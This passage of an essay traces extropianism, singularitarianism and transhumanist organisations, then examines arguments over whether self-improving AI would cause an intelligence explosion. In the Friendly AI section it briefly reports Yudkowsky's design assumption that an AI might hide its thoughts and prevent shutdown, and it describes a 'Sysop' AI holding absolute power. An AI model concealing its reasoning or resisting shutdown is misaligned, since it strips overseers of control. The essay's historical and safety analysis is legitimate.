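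More and Yudkowsky differed most deeply over human judgement. More left individuals to decide what would improve their own lives. Yudkowsky would accept a greater mind's verdict even if it went against humanity. He imagined a "Shiva-Singularity", in which any superintelligence would certainly exterminate everyone, and suggested that humanity might still share it as a goal, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

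### Why intelligence does not bring goodness

The Shiva-Singularity is tempting only if superintelligence is a reliable guide to what is good. In the April 2001 revision of the Principles, Yudkowsky wrote that there had been a point "where I was sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but he was no longer sure, and he did not know whether such ethics would resemble kindness. Elsewhere in the same text he kept his earlier confidence, writing that people can rely on intelligence "not being blindly destructive".

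Two months later, Yudkowsky (2001) treated benevolence as an engineering problem in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. He argued that designers could not count on the machine staying stupid or believing falsehoods, since neither would last.

His account of goals explains why they could not count on its intelligence either. A supergoal is something a mind values for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it values because it leads there. If $A$ is a goal and $E$ an event that may lead to it, then $E$ takes its desirability $D$ from $A$:

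$$D(E) = P(A \mid E) \times D(A).$$

In his example, $A$ is worth 14.81 and $E$ has an 83% chance of leading to it, so $E$ is worth 12.29. If the machine learns that the chance is only 10%, the value of $E$ falls to 1.48. Better knowledge can therefore change which means a mind chooses. But correcting the machine's predictions does not change the value of a supergoal, because that value does not depend on them.

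Yudkowsky illustrated this with a sponge. A mind that wants a wet sponge but believes that fire makes things wet will set the sponge on fire. Once it learns the truth, it will use water. A mind that wants a burnt sponge but believes that water burns things will wet the sponge, and once it learns the truth, it will use fire. Both minds are then better informed, but they still want opposite things.

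The argument that a superintelligence would be good because it is intelligent makes the same mistake. A superintelligence would presumably understand human ethics better than any philosopher. But to conclude that it would act ethically, you also have to assume that it cares about ethics, which does not follow from understanding it. One also cannot expect the machine to correct its own goals. Yudkowsky later argued that minds able to modify themselves precisely will tend to preserve the motives they started with. A machine that wants burnt sponges would judge a proposed new goal by how many burnt sponges it would lead to, and reject it.

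People do seem to improve their values by thinking about them, which is the best evidence on the other side. Yudkowsky accepted this. He wrote that as children grow up, they come to choose between moral beliefs by checking them for consistency, obvious bias and similar qualities. But people already have whatever makes them care about such checks, and a machine might not. The argument doesn't prove that a superintelligence would be bad. Some philosophers believe that moral truths motivate any fully rational mind, and if they are right, the danger is smaller. But that is a further claim about motivation and would need its own defence.

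### Designing a friendly mind

Yudkowsky divided the work of building a Friendly AI into three problems. Friendship content is getting the machine to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition is making it able to learn what is friendly, and structure is making it want to learn. He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. He argued that a list of prohibitions would be "worse than useless" without acquisition and structure, because the programmers would almost certainly make mistakes and the machine had to want to correct them.

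Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would not need orders from either party, because it could find out which side of the road had fewer accidents and choose that one. He admitted that most moral disputes are less tidy.

Yudkowsky also held that the designers had to assume the worst. A conservative revenue forecast for a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, but a conservative engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks. AI designers, like the engineer, had to assume that an AI may go from human level to superintelligence in weeks or hours, successfully hide its thoughts, and never give anyone the chance to shut it down. Yudkowsky considered the rapid takeoff both the most likely case and the most dangerous.

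For the content of Friendliness, Yudkowsky went back to something close to extropian self-direction. Under "volition-based Friendliness", the machine would prevent involuntary pain, death and alteration, and otherwise try to fulfil people's requests. In the extreme case it would become a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in human space, and would make it physically impossible to harm anyone without their permission. He argued that this would not be a dictatorship, because humans have an evolved tendency to abuse power, but a machine could hold absolute power without using it in ways people would object to.

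This gives individuals more protection than any open society could, but they would have no remedy if the designers had made a mistake. Consent is also difficult to define. Yudkowsky quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* about a citizen who goes mad and suffers for thousands of years because nobody may intervene without his consent and he is too damaged to give it. Yudkowsky asked how anyone would define consent, and why the citizen had not authorised help in advance.

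*Creating Friendly AI* says much more about what such a machine would need than about how to check whether someone had built one. Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, and he now wants to halt the development he once tried to speed up. He still holds to the distinction between means and ends.

### The singularitarian stance

Later singularitarians have mostly given up the duty to build superintelligence. Kurzweil used the name for anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, the futurist and self-described singularitarian David Wood defines the position by a set of views about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least as much common sense and general knowledge as a human. He holds that AGI is possible, could arrive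 within a few decades, and would fundamentally change human existence. He also holds that it would be very hard to control and that the results could be either dreadful or wonderful.

Wood is more careful about timing than the singularitarians of 2000 were. He cites Lord Kelvin, who said in 1902 that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful, and concludes that no one can rule out an early date. He also does not claim to know a latest date.

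Wood gives four reasons why superintelligence need not bring "superethics". Clever people are not always good. An AGI's ethics might differ from ours, and it might treat people the way builders treat an ant colony on a construction site. The machine people build may fall short of the ideal, and its makers may have programmed it to carry out orders even when it can see the harm. The last two reasons would hold even if a perfect superintelligence were bound to be good, so they are useful against anyone unpersuaded by the sponge argument.

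Wood's definition includes some people whom Yudkowsky's excluded. Someone who expects AGI soon, fears it and works only to prevent it would hold most of the singularitarian stance, but Yudkowsky would not have called that person a singularitarian in 2000.

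## How both movements relate to organised transhumanism

Although a stance like Wood's does not require an organisation, both movements had organisations, and for most of the 1990s they shared one. Many of the people who later set up broader or rival bodies had first argued with one another on the extropians' mailing list.

### The magazine, the list and the institute

Max More and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* in August or September 1988, printing 50 copies. *The Extropian Creed* describes its contents as a wild mix that included life extension, machine intelligence, uploading and alternative social systems. The mailing list began in 1991. A website followed in 1996 and replaced the paper magazine a year later.

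Accounts differ on when the Extropy Institute began. *Next Steps* (2006), the Institute's letter announcing its closure, says More and Bell formed it in 1990. The sociologist James Hughes gives 1992 in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), while Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* says it lasted 17 years, which would put its founding in 1989. The Institute's own date is probably the safest. Some of the disagreement may come from counting the magazine's early years, or from a delay before the founders formally established the Institute.

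Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* lists gatherings in 1994, 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2001, known as Extro 1 to Extro 5. Hans Moravec, the keynote speaker at Extro 1 in Sunnyvale, California, told the audience that robots would inevitably supersede humans. This view differs greatly from More's programme of self-directed improvement, so the Institute evidently did not expect its guests to share its philosophy.

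The mailing list mattered more than the conferences, since most people who thought of themselves as extropians never met another. Robin Hanson presented "idea futures" to the extropians, markets in which people would bet on disputed claims and so reveal how likely the claims were. Anders Sandberg ran a Swedish transhumanist group called Aleph. Nick Bostrom joined the discussions as a student, and Yudkowsky as a teenager.

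Hal Finney and Nick Szabo linked the extropians to the cypherpunks, programmers who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography instead of waiting for laws. Finney explained electronic cash to readers of *Extropy* in 1993, and Szabo wrote there in 1996 about "smart contracts", agreements that software enforces. Both men later worked on digital money, and in January 2009 Finney received the first bitcoin payment. Digital money appealed to extropians because a currency that runs on software without a central bank is a spontaneous order that people can build and use without first winning an election.

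The other overlap was with cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Extropians who wanted an unlimited lifespan but expected the necessary medicine to come too late had a reason to sign up. Max More did so while studying at Oxford, and Finney's body has been in storage in Arizona since 2014. Some people found the extropians through cryonics, including Regina Pancake, a prop maker for science-fiction films who had joined a cryonics organisation after a car crash.

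### What the reporters saw

Her story comes from *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover article for The Observer. The journalist Ed Regis had already attended Extro 1 and written about the extropians for *Wired* in October 1994. Hughes thought the *Wired* article did a great deal to make them known. Regis asked More about changing his name from O'Connor, and More said the new name stood for his goal, "always to improve, never to be static".

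McClellan found a much smaller movement than the publicity suggested. The Institute had about 360 paying members, and another 500 people followed the list. Its headquarters was an upstairs room in More's apartment, and it barely covered its costs. At a Sunday meeting in Los Angeles, members discussed a book, courses in future studies and a cable news channel that would report new genes and computer chips instead of disasters. The channel reminded McClellan of Soviet bulletins on tractor production.

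More's politics at the time were as radical as his ideas about technology. He proposed private ownership of the oceans and the air, arguing that anyone can pollute an unowned resource without paying for it. Romana Machado, a software engineer at Apple, had released a free program that hid messages in the least significant bits of other data. She had also published a list of five ways to fight entropy immediately. One was to buy a cryonics contract, and the others were conventional advice: look after your mind, look after your body, plan your finances and learn self-defence.

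McClellan called the group a cult in the headline text but treated it more fairly in the article. He noticed that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas, and he found More's calm arguments hard to resist. Less patient writers included Paulina Borsook, a *Wired* contributor who accused More of selfishness and elitism in a 1996 online debate, and the critic Mark Dery, who alleged "body-loathing". More had already told McClellan that he liked his body a great deal and that people who uploaded would want new ones.

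### A broader association

By the late 1990s some sympathetic readers had left the list or kept away from it. Hughes mentions its vicious arguments and says that women left because of an adolescent, hyper-masculine style of debate. European transhumanists were also less keen on anarcho-capitalism. Sandberg had already pointed out in 1994 that transhumanist ideas could combine with almost any politics. He thought the extropian combination had spread furthest because its supporters were the best organised.

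Bostrom and the British utilitarian philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Hughes dates it to 1997, but Bostrom's own account and SourceWatch's *Humanity+* both give 1998. Bostrom writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that they wanted a general organisation for transhumanists of every political view, and a more mature and academically respectable transhumanism, free of the cultishness that critics had seen in some earlier gatherings. The association immediately started a scholarly journal. In 2003 it held a conference at Yale, and the programme, *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*, included a bioethicist from the American Medical Association speaking on legal definitions of personhood.

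Bostrom, Sandberg, Pearce and several dozen others drafted the Transhumanist Declaration, a seven-point statement that first appeared in 1999. They affirmed a moral right to use technology to extend one's mental and physical capacities, a position extropians shared. They also warned that a disaster or war involving advanced technologies might wipe out intelligent life, called for forums where people could debate what to do, and advocated the well-being of all sentient beings. The association would support no party or political platform.

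Hughes treated these points as a clean break with the extropians, who he thought dismissed any talk of catastrophe. He exaggerated, since More helped with the documents and thought that biological warfare might destroy humanity. But the accompanying list of questions and answers does show a real difference. It first gave the extropian answer to the question of whether only the rich would benefit, which was that new products become cheaper and reach everyone. It then conceded that the rich might buy greater intelligence and use it to become richer still, and suggested that a society unwilling to accept this could redistribute wealth through taxes or cover genetic enhancements through social security.

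The association did set one political limit. In 2000 Hughes discovered neo-Nazi propaganda on a site in a ring of linked transhumanist websites. The ring's owner would not expel the site and closed the ring instead. In February 2002 the association voted that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism's "fundamental tolerance and humanist roots", and that groups promoting them could not affiliate. The same vote excluded UFO cults.

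### Democratic transhumanism

Hughes, who became the association's executive director, wanted more than neutrality. *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) adds a third axis to the economic and cultural axes of twentieth-century politics, running from people who would restrict human enhancement to people who welcome it. A person's position on this axis does not determine their position on the other two, so a supporter of enhancement can also support trade unions and the welfare state.

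He had several arguments against the libertarians. Voters worry about whether new technologies will be safe and who will get them. People committed only to individual liberty have little to offer on either point, so they will lose the political fights over cloning and stem cells. The state also pays for much of the science transhumanists depend on. And unenhanced people will need laws and solidarity to protect them from posthumans, which a movement of individuals each trying to get ahead is unlikely to build.

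On the question of access, More had told McClellan that benefits would trickle down to everyone over the long run. Whether that is good enough depends largely on how fast prices fall. Mobile phones went from a luxury to a near-universal possession in about twenty years, but surgery has not become cheap anywhere, because it needs hours of skilled labour. A memory pill might become cheap as phones did, while a brain implant might stay expensive because it requires surgery. Even a short delay could matter if enhanced people also use their advantage to pull further ahead.

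On control, Extropians reasonably replied that a government that pays for enhancements has to choose which ones to fund, and may come to treat the rest as suspect. Hughes could answer that a democracy can subsidise a treatment without making it compulsory or banning its rivals, as many do with contraception. But citizens would then have to trust majorities to stay tolerant of people who have altered themselves, and More had good reason to doubt that they would in 2002, when the American government was appointing opponents of enhancement to its bioethics council.

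That threat drew the extropians into politics as well. In 2001 Natasha Vita-More, an artist and More's wife, announced a Progress Action Coalition to defend biotechnology and artificial intelligence. In 2004 the Institute held an online summit. Its planned results, which are still on the Humanity+ website, included a statement to counter *Beyond Therapy*, the bioethics council's report on enhancement.

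Two years later the Institute's board voted unanimously to close. Vita-More, by then its president, wrote that the Institute considered its mission "essentially completed" and that the next task was to promote the proactionary principle. A libertarian blogger wrote in *Extropy Institute closing doors*, posted on the History News Network on 9 May 2006, that the Institute was "declaring 'victory'". The claim is reasonable if the mission was to develop a philosophy and get people talking about it, but nobody had achieved the longer lives or greater intelligence the movement sought. Completion was also an odd reason to stop for a movement that recognised no final state, though Vita-More presented the closure as a next step in practising the Principles.

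The association outlasted its rival and had taken the name Humanity+ by 2009. Bostrom and Hughes had founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in 2004 or 2005, and it became the home of the democratic transhumanists, who came to call themselves "technoprogressives". They needed a home outside Humanity+ because, as Hughes remembers it, libertarians and singularitarians campaigned together for seats on its board in 2009 and pushed out much of the left.

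### From the Singularity Institute to LessWrong

Singularitarians had their own institution by then. Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build the machine described in his plan. The institute did not need a mass membership, since a small research team needs only a few donors. Its best-known backer was Peter Thiel, the investor and PayPal co-founder.

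The Institute reached a wider public through the Singularity Summits, which it held from 2006, beginning at Stanford University. Kurzweil was a leading speaker, so audiences heard about both smoothly accelerating progress and runaway machine intelligence at the same event. The partnership ended when Singularity University took over the summits at the end of 2012. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had started it as a kind of business school for people who wanted to use accelerating technologies. A few weeks after giving up the summits, and with them the audience that the word "singularity" attracted, the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

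Yudkowsky had also been writing essays on how to reason well, first on Overcoming Bias, the blog he shared with Hanson, and from 2009 on LessWrong, a community site he founded. A reader could take part in LessWrong for years without hearing of extropy, but extropian interests such as cryonics survived there. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*, 2,565 people answered that year's survey, which included several questions about cryonics.

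### How many were libertarians?

In January 2006, critics on the extropians' list were calling the World Transhumanist Association a socialist organisation. Hughes (2006) replied in *Politics of the WTA* with the results of two surveys of its members. Members answered the question "How would you describe your politics?", and Hughes sorted the more than twenty possible answers into groups.

| Answers, as Hughes grouped them | 2003 | 2005 |
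|---|---|---|
| Libertarian, European liberal, anarcho-capitalist, Randian, minarchist | 23% | 22% |
| Libertarian socialist, democratic socialist, left anarchist, communist | 14% | 17% |
| Progressive, Green, social democrat, US-style liberal, radical | 21% | 21% |
| Moderate | 7% | 8% |
| Christian Democrat, conservative, far right | 4% | 2% |
| "Upwinger" or advocate of a future political system | 8% | 10% |
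| Other | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | 15% | 12% |

"Upwinger" was FM-2030's word for someone whose politics lay beyond left and right. Libertarians and socialists were each a minority on any count. Without the European liberals, many of whom accept a welfare state, the libertarian group would shrink to 17% and 15%. Broadly left-wing members made up 35% and then 38%.

The extropians looked very different. In a poll of their mailing list in February and March 2002, which Hughes reports without a sample size, 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and another 15% chose other views that mostly favoured a minimal state. More than 80% were male and more than half were under 30. Max More had by then replaced Spontaneous Order with Open Society in his principles, so the change had done little to alter who subscribed.

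Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, reports more than 1,100 replies across the association's two surveys, though he dates the earlier one to 2004. If each survey had about 550 replies, the margin of sampling error on a figure of 22% would be about three and a half points either way, far too small to explain the gap between the two groups. However, the respondents in all these polls chose to take part, and people with strong views tend to answer more readily, so the figures describe the active members of two organisations better than they describe transhumanists in general.

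### How many expected a singularity?

In the extropian poll, respondents gave a date for "the next major breakthrough or shakeup" that would radically reshape humanity's future. Their average answer was 2017, and only 21% expected no such event, just equal acceleration in every area. That wording could cover a cure for ageing or a new source of energy, so the poll does not show that four in five extropians believed in Vinge's singularity.

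The association asked a narrower question in its third survey, released in January 2008. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, reports that almost a third of respondents expected emerging technologies to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds, a critic of the movement, concludes that a large minority was happy to promote technologies it expected to do great harm. But "cataclysmic" can also mean simply violent and sweeping, and a member who expected an upheaval might have joined in the hope of making it less dangerous.

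The question is a poor test of belief in a singularity. Kurzweil would have had to answer no, because he dates the singularity to 2045. Max More would have objected to "abrupt". Someone who expected engineered viruses to cause a global collapse could have answered yes without believing in superintelligence.

A later survey, in 2013, covered singularitarianism by name. Of the more than 400 IEET readers who replied, 48% called themselves technoprogressive. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) reports that almost half of respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, a quarter supported transhumanism only, and a third supported neither. These groups account for everybody, so hardly anyone can have supported singularitarianism alone, although Yudkowsky's 2000 definition would have allowed it.

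Only 52% of the singularitarians in that survey, and 31% of the other respondents, expected an abrupt, cataclysmic change, even though the deadline had moved to 2050. Hughes admitted that he could not tell what supporters of the singularity had in mind. He also argued that the idea suited libertarians, who could leave inequality and climate change for a superintelligence to solve. His figures provide little support for this argument, because 58% of the radical leftists supported singularitarianism, against 45% of everyone else. He suggested that the left, too, has long been attached to the idea of sudden ruptures followed by a new social order.

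### What a transhumanist can reject

The association had hoped to find ten statements that people could use to tell whether they were transhumanists. In the 2005 survey, 95% agreed that people have a right to use technology to extend their capacities and control their own lives, 94% that openness to new technology works better than bans, and 92% that it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent. Fewer supported living hundreds of years (80%) or uploading, even if it were the only way to remain conscious (78%). None of the ten statements mentioned a singularity, a date or the free market.

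Some of this agreement was to be expected, since the questions on rights and bans closely follow the Declaration, which members had presumably read before joining. The disagreements are more informative. A fifth of members did not say that a life of several centuries would be good, although extropians had made long life a priority from the start. About a quarter described themselves as religious or spiritual, including a few Catholics, Muslims and Hindus, so members could differ from the majority on religion as well as on long life.

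Extropians, singularitarians and democratic transhumanists share three beliefs that are essential to transhumanism: people have no duty to accept the present limits of the human body and brain, technology will probably make it possible to exceed them, and each person should decide whether to do so. Yudkowsky's imagined Sysop was meant to protect that choice as firmly as More's open society, and Hughes wanted governments to pay for enhancement so that the poor could choose it too.

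A transhumanist can support human enhancement and reject nearly everything else in the two movements. More stopped treating the market as essential, and he expected a surge in technological progress rather than a singularity. The technoprogressives accept that artificial intelligence and brain science may advance quickly, but they doubt that a machine will become superintelligent overnight, and they want democratic governments to manage the risks. One can also support enhancement and think that nobody should build a superintelligence, which is roughly Yudkowsky's current view.

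### What remains in 2026

The Extropy Institute survives as an online library of its documents, and the mailing list that replaced the original has outlasted the institute itself. Humanity+ and the IEET still exist, but they are small and have little influence on the current debate about artificial intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, where Bostrom and Sandberg worked on many of the subjects once discussed on the list, closed in April 2024.

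Singularitarianism has lasted best, though it has also changed the most. MIRI turned from technical research to public campaigning in 2024, and now tries to stop anyone from building the kind of AI it was founded to create. LessWrong, run by a separate non-profit, remains one of the main places where people who work on AI safety publish and debate their ideas.

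## Would greater intelligence make progress explode?

Vinge and Yudkowsky both expected the first superhuman minds to build better ones, each in less time than the last. The extropians' mailing list was divided in 1998 over whether this would happen, and LessWrong's readers still argue about it. The answer depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before. Robin Hanson explained this most simply in his 1998 comment on Vinge.

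### An engineer who gets 1% smarter

Hanson described a single engineer whose task is to redesign itself to be 1% smarter. He thought people who expect an explosion assume that intelligence multiplies the speed of mental work and that this task stays equally hard as the engineer improves. Under those assumptions, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

Hanson gave no figures, but they are easy to supply. Suppose the first improvement takes a week. The engineer then works 1% faster, so the second takes slightly less than a week, the third less again, and all of them together take

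$$1 + \frac{1}{1.01} + \frac{1}{1.01^2} + \dots = 101 \text{ weeks}.$$

Now suppose each improvement also needs 1% more work than the last. The extra work cancels the extra speed, so every improvement takes a week and intelligence grows exponentially. If each improvement needs about 2% more work than the last, each takes longer than the one before, and intelligence grows only in a straight line.

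| Extra work per step | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 51 weeks | 25 weeks | 13 weeks | infinite at 101 weeks |
| 0.5% | 59 weeks | 42 weeks | 30 weeks | infinite at about 201 weeks |
| 1% | 70 weeks | 70 weeks | 70 weeks | exponential |
| 1.5% | 83 weeks | 117 weeks | 166 weeks | slower than exponential |
| 2% | 100 weeks | 200 weeks | 400 weeks | linear |

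The first doubling takes between one and two years in every case, so someone who had seen only that doubling could not easily tell which kind of growth was under way. Progress never stops in any of these cases. It would stop only if the work per step rose without limit as the engineer neared some ceiling.

Hanson expected the work to get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so later years of schooling add less. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then more slowly. For decades, computers had made engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had also become harder to design.

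The first two examples are weak evidence about a machine that redesigns itself, because mastering algebra does not give a student a better brain for learning calculus. The third is closer, because better chips helped engineers design the next ones. Growth in that case stayed roughly exponential, although people still did most of the work.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) returned to the chip example on the mailing list. Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky's story of computers that keep halving their own doubling time was the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. But he pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of hardware, and he did not think that twice as many chip researchers would halve it. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the story only to illustrate positive feedback. A week earlier, he had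 written that the two sides needed a specific model with assumptions people could challenge, because otherwise they could only trade analogies.

### Max More's two doubts

More was sure that engineers would eventually build a machine as intelligent as a human, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. In his comment on Vinge, he pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, but cognitive scientists had not yet used it to raise anyone to a higher level. He saw no reason why machines should do better. A faster machine would help, but a community of researchers can already get much of the same benefit by dividing the work. Enormous improvements in intelligence might therefore take years, decades or even centuries.

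Max More also doubted that a superintelligence would change everything within weeks, because it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would have to wait for the results of experiments. He thought a computer scientist would more readily imagine a mind transforming the world overnight than an economist would.

Faster thinking can speed up research only so far, because experiments still take time. Suppose researchers spend nine-tenths of a project thinking and one-tenth waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks a million times faster would finish the project only about ten times sooner, and thinking even faster would gain almost nothing. If they spend half the project waiting, faster thinking can at most double the pace.

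This limit varies widely by field. A drug trial takes months because patients' bodies take months to respond, while a test of a new program may take minutes. More's second doubt is therefore a strong objection to predictions of sudden change in medicine or manufacturing, but a weaker one for software.

### Copying and speed

The usual reply to More's first doubt is that AIs, unlike cognitive scientists, can be copied. Anna Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, argued that if human effort is enough to produce AI this century, a large population of sped-up AIs could produce a rapid cascade of further improvements. People need more than twenty years to raise and train a new researcher, but they can copy a program in minutes, and the copy starts with all of the original's information.

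Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, quantify this reply. They estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. In 1998, More conceded that millions of very fast minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", so he might not have disputed much of this. But a million copies of one program may share the same blind spots, and many would waste time on the same ideas.

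The argument for explosive progress starts with hardware. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared processors that run two billion cycles a second with neurons that fire about a hundred times a second. He suspected that a medium-sized group of computers with the right software could think much faster than a person. He also noted that our ancestors' brains took five million years to grow fivefold, while an AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. That expansion looks harder now than in 2008, because the strongest AI systems already run on large numbers of scarce, specialised chips.

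### Could one project pull ahead?

Yudkowsky wrote *Hard Takeoff* during a long exchange with Hanson on their shared blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, runaway increase in intelligence, and much of the debate was about whether it could happen inside a single project while everyone else fell behind.

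Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who explained in 1962 how computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

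Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because too little of his team's output increased its ability to produce more. Using a mouse doesn't change a person's brain, but an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would improve the very thing that makes the improvements. Returning to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, he argued that an AI improving itself slowly might cross the threshold just by acquiring more computers, as a pile of uranium does when someone adds more material. He expected another jump when the AI could do AI theory as well as its designers.

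He also argued that gradual growth was improbable. Once a system works on itself, improvements should either fail to lead to more improvements or lead to runaway growth, and a smooth rise would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. The arithmetic of Hanson's engineer suggests that the law need not be so exact. If each step needs 0.9% more work, the first three doublings take 67, 63 and 59 weeks. If it needs 1.1% more, they take 72, 77 and 83. Both would look like steady growth for years. The first step might also take a decade instead of a week, which would lengthen every later step in proportion.

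Yudkowsky's better argument was to ask why, if intelligence gets harder to improve, the difficulty should become serious at about the human level and not far above it. Blind evolution produced human brains, and nothing known about them suggests they are near a limit.

The two men agreed on much of the analysis. Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, and Yudkowsky accepted them all and added more. For example, leaked information and shared standards keep competitors close, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices lets one pull ahead. Hanson expected many small choices and plenty of leaks, while Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights. They debated again in June 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. Support for Yudkowsky fell from 45 votes to 32 and support for Hanson from 40 to 33, so the audience mostly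 became less sure. In his summary, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson called it quite unlikely that one team could find an innovation that took it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks.

So far, the industry has looked more like what Hanson expected. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only four months. But the importance of a four-month lead depends on how fast the leader is improving. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, four months would bring more than three years of progress at today's pace. Hanson's confidence that no project would pull far ahead therefore depends partly on his view that improvement would not accelerate so much.

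### Chalmers's version of the argument

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, tried to state the argument carefully enough for critics to say which step they rejected. In *The Singularity* (2010) he wrote "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence, as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. In outline, he argued:

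1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" within decades, far slower than the hours or weeks Yudkowsky had in mind. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones, such as a disaster, a deliberate ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thought problems of motivation were the most serious. Allowing for defeaters makes the argument easier to defend, because a successful ban would not refute it. It also means the argument gives reason to expect a superintelligence only if there are separate reasons to think no defeater will occur.

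Chalmers supported the second premise by arguing that people would probably create AI by a method they could extend. Parents can produce a mind of human intelligence without knowing how to produce a better one, but engineers who have written or trained a program can usually keep improving it.

The third premise needs a further assumption. Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", according to which an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a thousandfold in 73 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

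His evidence was that small differences in intelligence between people can lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, yet he helped to invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing of importance. This shows that a somewhat better designer can achieve much more on a given problem, but it doesn't show how much harder the next problem will be. The results in the table for Hanson's engineer depend on that increase in difficulty.

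### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

David Thorstad, another philosopher, disputes this part of the argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks a claim of such extraordinary growth needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it. He argues that good ideas become harder to find. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling on schedule took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. He also argues that bottlenecks and physical limits will slow improvement, and that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest, steady gains in what programs can do.

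The chip figures support him less than they seem to. While research effort rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold. In terms of Hanson's engineer, each 1% improvement made the next one only about 0.2% harder. If chips had done the research themselves, and doubling a chip's transistors had doubled the research it did, progress would have exploded despite the rising difficulty.

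Thorstad could answer that the second "if" is false. A computer with a million times the power does not play chess a million times better, and Vinge had the same worry when he suggested that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware. The copying argument partly avoids this difficulty. Doubling the efficiency of an AI researcher may not make it twice as clever, but its owner can run two of them on the same machines. The explosion then depends on how much more a larger workforce can discover, not on how cleverness rises with computing power. Thorstad's objection still applies if the important discoveries need better minds and not just more of them.

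### What decides between a burst and a fizzle

Most recent models of automated AI research count workers in this way. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces them to an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 to explain the growth of technology. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, $L$ the amount of research labour and $C$ the computing power available to run AI researchers. Then

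$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}, \qquad L = CA,$$

where $\delta$ is a constant. The second equation says that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers the same computers can run. Putting it into the first gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is the percentage of extra work in Hanson's example, so a $\beta$ of 0.5 means each 1% improvement makes the next one 0.5% harder. The number $\lambda$ measures how well research divides among many workers. Twice as many researchers get twice as much done if $\lambda$ is 1, but only 41% more if it is 0.5, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.

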